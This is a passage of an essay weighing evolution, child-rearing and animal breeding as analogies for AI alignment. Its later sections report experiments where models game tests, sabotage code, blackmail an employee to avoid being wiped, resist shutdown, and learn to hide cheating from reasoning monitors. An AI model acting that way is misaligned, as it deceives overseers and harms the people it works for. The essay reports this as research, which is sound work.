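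The same difference explains the sudden rise in human abilities. Once people could teach one another, each generation passed on some of what it had learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He concludes that the sharp left turn happened because nearly everything brains learned had previously been lost between generations, and that AI developers are not causing any comparable loss.

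He also denies that modern people are an example of minds trained in one environment and then released into another. People alive today have brain circuits much like those of their ancestors, but they learned their desires from growing up in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, so the differences between them do not show how one trained mind behaves when its surroundings change.

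Pope's argument greatly weakens evolution as a forecast for AI, but the example is still relevant. Ancestral conditions selected the genes that build our reward circuits, and those circuits now reward behaviour that no longer spreads the genes. Byrnes agrees with Pope that a human lifetime is much closer to AI training than evolution is, but he thinks evolution is a legitimate example for claims about all learning processes, even if it is an unusual one. Pope accepts that AI abilities could rise suddenly for other reasons, such as AIs doing much of the research on AI, though he expects most alignment methods to keep working if that happens.

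### Counting people, or counting genes

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, disagrees with the usual verdict and regards the human brain as one of evolution's successes, because there are about eight billion humans, far more than any other ape. He considers individuals who do not want children irrelevant, since evolution works by trying out many imperfect individuals and only the species' record counts. In his view, evolution would have failed if a species had become too clever to reproduce and died out. He points out that archaeologists could have found several such species but have not.

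Cannell acknowledges that this record is biased, because people could discuss the question only if their ancestors had not failed in that way. Byrnes points out that the history of life fits two ideas equally well. One is that selection rewards copies of DNA molecules, and the other is that it rewards copies of the same information in any form, including computer simulations. If people one day upload their minds and give up DNA, the outcome will be a complete failure by the first standard and perhaps a triumph by the second, and nothing that has happened so far shows which standard is correct. Cannell replies that future failures are speculation and cannot count as evidence yet.

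The population figure is also weak evidence of what people want. Humanity grew to eight billion mainly because farming and medicine kept more children alive. If people were using their intelligence to spread their genes, many would queue to donate sperm or eggs, and almost nobody does. By Cannell's measure, chickens are even more successful, with more than 20 billion alive at a time, but few people would want an AI to treat them the way farmers treat chickens.

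Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, whether genes, ideas, tools or rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By that standard, she says, humans are doing astonishingly well because they might spread to other galaxies, even if they would rather have dogs than as many children as possible. She adds that humanity might still destroy itself.

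The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that natural selection favours genes that outcompete their rivals, not existence as such, even when the winners are driving their whole group to extinction. Byrnes made a point that matters more for AI. Staying alive and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that clever creatures with all sorts of drives do both. He would be far more optimistic if developers wanted only an AI that was good at surviving. Kindness is different because it isn't useful for every goal.

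### What one history can support

Sotala's weaker version has the firmest support of all these arguments. A process can favour one result for millions of years and still produce minds that do not want it. This is a clear counterexample to the belief that a mind trained for a goal must come to hold it. Byrnes thinks that refuting this belief, which some people do hold, is nearly the only good use of the evolution comparison.

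One counterexample shows that training can go wrong but not how often, just as one plane crash does not establish the risk per flight. It also does not show how bad the result would be if someone were trying to prevent it. Nobody supervised human evolution, checked whether people cared about fitness, or changed the conditions when they did not. Animal breeders do all of these things for the traits they want, and their work provides many cases to study.

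### Breeding people for friendliness

Christiano proposes breeding as a better comparison for this reason. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour seen in humans today. If the cleverest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully at every stage, he would expect it to fail only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities". He has also argued that breeding an animal to be docile is much easier than breeding it to care about a complicated goal.

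Breeders can estimate their progress with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the average of their whole generation. R is how far their offspring's average lies above that generation's average. The symbol h² stands for heritability, or more strictly the part of it that passes predictably from parents to offspring.

Suppose a test of friendliness has an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and only the highest-scoring fifth of people have children. If the scores follow a bell curve, these parents average about 64, so S is 14. With a heritability of 0.4, R is 0.4 × 14, or 5.6, and their children average 55.6. If heritability and the spread of scores stayed the same, the average would reach 78 after five generations, above the scores of more than 99 per cent of the original population. Christiano expects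 breeding to work in this range. Beyond it, the equation cannot be used to tell whether a higher score would still mean greater friendliness.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, use domestication to answer the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition will make AIs selfish, as it has made most animals. They reply that the result depends on who does the selecting. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. But they warn that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They also think AIs that copied themselves without human control could come to compete as wild animals do, like domestic animals that have gone feral.

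### The tame foxes

A Soviet experiment shows how quickly deliberate breeding can change behaviour. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, starting with about 130 animals from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut ran the work for decades. Experimenters offered each young fox food, tried to touch it, and observed how it reacted. They usually let no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed.

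Trut reported in 1999 that about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes reacted to people was genetic. Selection as strict as this puts the chosen parents about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations in the first generation. The foxes did change fast, and by the tenth generation 18 per cent of the pups belonged to what Trut called the elite, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The elite made up 35 per cent of pups by the twentieth generation and more than 70 per cent by the late 1990s.

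The experimenters deliberately gave the foxes little human contact, so that upbringing could not explain the difference. They also bred a second line for aggression and transplanted embryos between the two. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers, not the foxes that bore and raised them.

Some of the traits that many accounts attribute solely to breeding the foxes for tameness, such as floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, may have been present before Belyaev's experiment began. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) point out that the founding foxes descended from animals that Canadian farmers had bred for fur since the nineteenth century, so the experiment did not begin with wild animals. Photographs from long before the experiment also show friendly foxes with patchy coats. Lord and colleagues accept that selection made the foxes tamer, but the experiment is weaker evidence than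 people often suppose of how fast a wild species could change.

Fox breeding also provides little evidence about kindness. Breeders selected foxes for how they responded to people, and got the responses they selected for. A fox that licks a stranger's hand enjoys company or lacks fear, and neither requires concern for how the stranger is doing.

### Traits nobody checks

In January 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong used dogs to extend the breeding comparison. The writer argued that dogs evolved to behave well in the places where people kept them, not to maximise their fitness in every possible setting, and that by this standard they are a fairly reassuring case. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

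The writer was less sure about a dog with superhuman intelligence. It might replace humans with better owners, who loved dogs more and never grew tired of throwing sticks. Such a dog would still have all the traits its breeders gave it, including its love of human company. The breeders never had to decide whether a dog should care about people's own plans, because no dog had ever been able to interfere with them.

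A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related objection to Christiano's argument. Tigers hunt in green forests with bright orange coats, and selection never acted against the colour because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. A deer inspecting tigers would approve a coat that any human could see at once. Breeders also get results they did not want, such as pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. The colleague expects worse from AI, because a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal whose possible variations are limited, whereas an AI could differ from its trainers' expectations in ways they do not know how to check.

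A critic answered that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so they are less likely to have bizarre hidden features than this argument implies. The critic thought the harder problem was choosing training examples whose simplest solution is the one the trainers want. The staff member agreed that networks tend to favor simple solutions but did not think the tendency was strong enough to remove the danger.

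Breeders can calculate how far a trait they aren't selecting for will move if they know how much its genes overlap with those of the trait they are selecting for. Suppose that eagerness to please is as heritable as friendliness, has the same spread, and has a genetic correlation of 0.5 with it. Each 5.6-point gain in friendliness then brings a 2.8-point gain in eagerness to please. After five generations of such gains, the average person would be more eager to please than about 92 per cent of the original population, although nobody had selected for that. Such people might be pleasant company, but they might also be dangerously easy for a tyrant to command.

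Selection can also have welcome side effects. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that pups from the tame line of foxes followed a pointing hand to hidden food about as well as dog puppies did, although no one had selected them for this ability. Traits that a breeder doesn't check may or may not do harm, so the breeder has to keep looking for new ones.

Neither the foxes nor any breed of dog had to stay friendly while becoming cleverer than its breeders. A fox also can't work out what a test is for. People in Christiano's breeding programme could, and a selfish man who wanted children would have good reason to act friendly during the test. Boudry and Friederich consider the same worry about AI and answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it does little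 to solve the breeder's problem, because some people in the population are selfish from the start.

Christiano's answer is to test the candidates in situations where a friendly person and a selfish one would act differently, including some where nobody seems to be watching. He would have supervisors nearly as clever as the candidates design the tests. The silent dice guesses in the German mentoring study were a test of this kind, but they could not show which individuals had lied, and a breeder would need to know that.

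## How far an AI in training resembles a child or an evolving species

Breeding a friendlier population takes generations, but developers can train an AI in months. Most current AI assistants rely on a language model, a program that produces text. Developers start with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous amount of human writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent improves the model's predictions by slightly changing its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement, in which the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely.

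| | A child | An evolving species | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Connections in one brain | Genes in a population | Weights in one network |
| How often | Continually | Once a generation | After each batch of text or answers |
| Who chooses the reward | Genes build the reward circuits, and adults add praise and blame | Nobody | The developers |
| Does the concept of the goal exist before training? | Partly, since toddlers notice when someone needs help | No | Usually, thanks to pretraining |
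| Are there innate social drives? | Yes, in most children | Some species have evolved them | No, but the model learns from people who have them |
| Does reinforcement continue after training? | Yes, for life | Selection never stops | Usually not while people use the model |

### What each update changes

By number of updates, a language model looks more like a species than a child. OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, on about 300 billion word fragments in batches of 3.2 million, or roughly 94,000 updates. Modern humans have existed for perhaps 11,000 generations, while Pope estimated that a brain makes 1.2 billion adjustments in its first 20 years.

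But what each update can do matters more than the number of updates. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Natural selection depends only on how many descendants an animal leaves. A model's weights also hold what it has learned, as the connections in a brain do, whereas genes hold instructions for building a brain that has yet to learn. When a trainer marks down a cruel answer, the update changes the weights that produced it. This is more like correcting a child than selecting among her descendants, and it is more precise than either.

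Evolution is a better comparison for how training relates to what a model learns during a conversation. Tom Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and showed that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. That learning disappears when the conversation ends, much as most of what a person learns disappears at death. Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop and this brief learning as an inner loop, so training could correspond to evolution and each conversation to a lifetime. However, developers can reward a particular act for being kind, which evolution never did, so upbringing is the closer match for how kindness gets into a mind.

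### Rewards without social drives

Developers have more control over rewards than parents do. A mother can praise her daughter for sharing, but she cannot make the girl enjoy another child's relief. Developers can reward anything they can measure, and they can quickly change the measure if it produces bad results.

But AI developers have less to work with than parents do. Most children are born with something that makes them care about other people, whether it is Byrnes's approval reward or a simpler sympathy. A language model has no built-in equivalent. Its rewards depend on the person or program scoring its output, so a harmful shortcut that the scorer misses gets as much reward as honest work.

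Human writing might make up for part of this. *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, an essay that imagines an AI with a loving mother and playmates, argues that an AI's training matters more than the differences between chips and brains. Separately trained networks tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in pictures. The essay suggests that capable minds might come to share values too, since values consist partly of concepts. It concedes that models that have only been pretrained are still quite alien.

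The step from concepts to values is the weak one. A nurse and a torturer both need to understand pain, and the ringleaders among school bullies understood other children better than their victims did. Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about both kindness and cruelty, including how kind and cruel people talk and what they would do.

### Knowing what honesty is

Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean before its trainers start rewarding honesty and helpfulness. Carlsmith thinks this difference matters a lot because it makes training more likely to base the model's motives on those concepts. He accepts, however, that a mind can understand a concept perfectly and not care about it.

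He also points out that fairly basic training has produced models that usually act decently, even in situations somewhat unlike those in training. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in experiments, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing a task. He complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence for their view but ignore the many times nothing strange happens. Even so, he expects that fully understanding current models would show their motives to be quite alien.

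Carlsmith is less alarmed by this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, because he wants AIs to follow instructions and refuse certain actions, rather than pursue their own picture of an ideal future. A person who refuses to lie will not lie today even if that leads her to tell five lies next week, because she is not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI with a similar refusal to seize power could be safe even if its idea of a good world were badly wrong. The toddlers Kochanska studied were also much better at leaving a forbidden toy alone than at keeping up a tedious task, so restraint may be easier to teach.

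He acknowledges a standard objection to this plan. An AI that pursues some other goal hard enough may find a harmful method that its scruples don't quite rule out. For example, an AI that won't lie may look for a way to gain power without technically lying.

The concepts a model learns early also include some that training can reinforce by mistake. A model that has a concept of honesty can also predict what its raters will believe, and answers based on either will usually score well. Trainers who want the model to care about honesty may therefore teach it to say what raters will believe, much as a mother who praises her daughter for sharing may teach her to share only when her mother is watching.

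### What caregivers do

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that researchers should learn from parents, grandparents and teachers, who already produce new intelligent beings with roughly the right values. They pass on what earlier generations valued and give children a protected place to experiment, so that each generation can change its goals when its circumstances change.

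Gopnik thinks this answers a problem with simply training machines to do what people want. People often want contradictory things. She wanted to write her column and to keep scrolling through the news, and a machine that watched her behaviour could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. A really intelligent machine would also need to notice when its old goals no longer made sense. She doubts that anyone should want robots that suppress their own goals and carry out their owners' wishes.

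Her case supports the comparison with upbringing, but it implies giving an AI the freedom to reject some of what it was taught, which many developers would be reluctant to do. A good parent accepts that a daughter may reject the family's religion or politics. Surveys of people who have left their childhood faith show how often this happens, and those who leave usually keep a concern for others. Developers who gave an AI the same freedom would be relying on it to revise the right beliefs and values. A parent can take that risk partly because one adult who turns out badly can do only limited harm.

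### A narrow range of ability

Even the largest human studies cover only a small part of the range of ability that the argument about AI requires. In the Swedish records, about 17 per cent of men gave to charity, and the share rose by 7.1 percentage points with each standard deviation of cognitive ability. At that rate, the share would reach an impossible 102 per cent at twelve standard deviations above average. The rise must slow before then, but the records cannot show where, or whether giving eventually declines.

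Reflection raises a similar problem. Suppose each serious argument a person meets has a 1 per cent chance of permanently overturning one of her values. After ten such arguments, the chance that the value has gone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, so she will look stable. After 500, it is more than 99 per cent, and an AI that thinks quickly and runs in many copies could go through that many in an afternoon. Real arguments are not independent, and people can change their minds back, but the example shows why a value that survives a lifetime of human thought might not survive far more of it.

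Ability might also grow faster than judgement. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* predicts that AI "will become smart before it becomes wise" and may come to regret a violent adolescence, because the benefits of wisdom take a long time to appear, so the pressures that favour it act slowly, while computers are already fast. While young people's judgement is still developing, their limited physical abilities and legal rights usually keep them from doing anything their whole country couldn't undo.

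### Kindness among near-equals

Most adults in the human studies also lived among people who could fight back, complain or take their business elsewhere. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the gap between training and later use with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is an easy test, while a wooden one with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a hard one. Expecting a model trained as a chatbot to still behave well when running the world is closer to the hard case.

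To study how power affects people's conduct, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) asked undergraduates how much being caring, fair and generous mattered to their sense of who they were. Some then wrote about a time they had power over someone, and others about an ordinary day. Afterward, each could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Each point improved their chance of winning $100 but left less for everyone else.

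After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whether or not morality was central to their sense of self. After writing about power, those who cared less about being moral took about 7.5 points, and those who cared more took about 5.5. On this evidence, power exaggerates the dispositions people already have. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to instil kindness in an AI before giving it power.

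In a later, less encouraging test, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave leaders real power over how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing payments that reduced the group's total, and they did this more when they had more followers and a wider choice of payments. In a second experiment, more honest people abused their position less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson (2019), however, found that responsibility for subordinates could make people feel solidarity with them and act less selfishly.

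These results are not fully consistent. Remembering power is a poor substitute for having it, and a leader in a laboratory knows that the experimenter is in charge and that the session will soon end. Bendahan's experiment is the better guide because real money was at stake and the leaders made repeated decisions. It suggests that a good disposition helps at first but may not be enough. Rulers would be a more realistic comparison, but most of them sought power, so they were probably unusual before they had it.

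Carlsmith's account of why an AI might not go rogue helps explain why power matters. The AI might be content with what it can get by permitted means, object to the methods it would have to use, fear the consequences of failing, or have little use for power. Unlike a dishonest manager in an ordinary company, an AI that nobody could stop would have no good reason to fear failing, so its restraint would depend more on its objection to harming people.

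People do sometimes treat much weaker beings well. Gopnik points out that the usual theories of morality, in which people trade favours for mutual benefit, do not fit a father with a helpless baby. The father has come to count the baby's interests among his own instead of bargaining with it. This is the best human example of what people would want from a far more capable AI. But the AI would be in the father's position without the evolved drives that his care rests on, and his care is for one particular child.

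### One bad lesson that changes everything

Experiments can directly test whether AI models learn as children do. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The trained model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. On a chosen set of open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, while none of the original model's were. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

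Training on the same flawed code did almost no wider harm when the user in the training examples had asked for the code in order to teach a security class. So what the model learned depended on what writing the code implied about its author.

Human development gave reason to expect part of this, but not its scale. When Grusec and Redler praised eight-year-olds' character, the effect also carried over to new situations. But a programmer who hid flaws in 6,000 programs, though dishonest, would probably not start telling strangers that machines should enslave humanity.

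Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that he thinks training sometimes changes which character the model plays. Pretraining has taught it to imitate a huge number of characters, including villains, and a villain would write sabotaged code. He also reports that stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. A child, by contrast, has one developing character and no ready-made alternatives.

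The model's change of character can also be quick to reverse. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore a model that had gone bad in this way. Findings about how slowly human dispositions change may therefore not apply to a mind that can swap one character for another this quickly.

Learning to cheat can have the same effect on a model as training on flawed code. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research, taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real exercises, where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the code for their own paper.

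Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself. This resembles Kochanska's situational compliance, in which a child tidies only while her mother is prompting her. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable there, the model still cheated, but the cheating mostly did not spread to other misconduct. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether cheating was presented as allowed, much as a child can learn to trick an opponent in a hiding game without concluding that she is a liar.

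### Good character that stays in its place

If one bad lesson can spread so far, a good one might too, though Anthropic's experience has been mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

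Children, like trained models, can behave well in one situation and badly in another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and the correlations between different kinds of test averaged only a little over 0.2. Roger Burton (1963) later found more consistency in the same data, but honesty still depended heavily on the situation. Shard theorists would expect this in both people and models, because they think training strengthens a response in the situations where it was rewarded.

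OpenAI has had broader success. It used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found improvements on a range of other tests, according to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on a small open model with only 100 updates. The trained model also better resisted users' instructions to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two newer models.

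Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models and that the models had less room to improve. The second explanation also applies to the German toddlers whose helping did not increase with praise, and it may partly explain why bad training appears to spread further than good training. A model that already behaves well on 98 per cent of a test can improve by at most two percentage points but can worsen by up to 98.

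### Reasons and drills

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models learn from reasons, as children seem to. The paper used invented dilemmas in which an AI could do something seriously wrong to achieve its goal. In one, the AI reads in company emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22 per cent of the time.

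Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and why the act would be wrong. Training on these cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, even though the AI made the same decision in both sets.

In a third set, which was less like the test, a user had the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on this set worked as well as the best drills with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document setting out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of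 misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

Hoffman's work on explaining harm to children gives grounds to expect reasons to work better than drills. So does the finding that toddlers became more helpful when their parents had them explain a character's feelings, since the model also learned by producing explanations itself. The success of advice is more surprising, because people can give good advice without following it. Ethics professors give excellent reasons but behave about as well as their colleagues, and three-year-olds in Boston recommended equal shares while keeping most of the stickers. A model may have fewer appetites that conflict with its own advice than a professor who condemns meat but still likes how it tastes.

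However, the examples with reasons may simply have been better written, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work. Two of their other results suggest that the training did not change the whole model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, as though it had learned good behavior as a trait of a character called Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Similarly, a child can know how a good child would behave without wanting to behave that way.

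Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so the model was like a child who leaves a kind home for a kind school. A harder test would follow the lessons with long training that rewarded results and ignored how the model achieved them. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. They experimented mainly on small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models grow more capable.

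### Penalising what a model admits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model plans to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which penalties for cheating also applied to this reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common.

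The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the amount of cheating rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalties could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before.

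Given the lying at the West African school that beat its pupils, one would have expected this, though the causes differ. The children presumably lied because they feared a beating. The model needed neither fear nor a plan to cheat silently, because the penalties made only open cheating less likely.

More capable models may also need to write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Children get better at concealing lies as they grow, and a parent can judge only by what they say and do. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, and Lindsey's team is working on ways to use that activity to catch misconduct the model never mentions.
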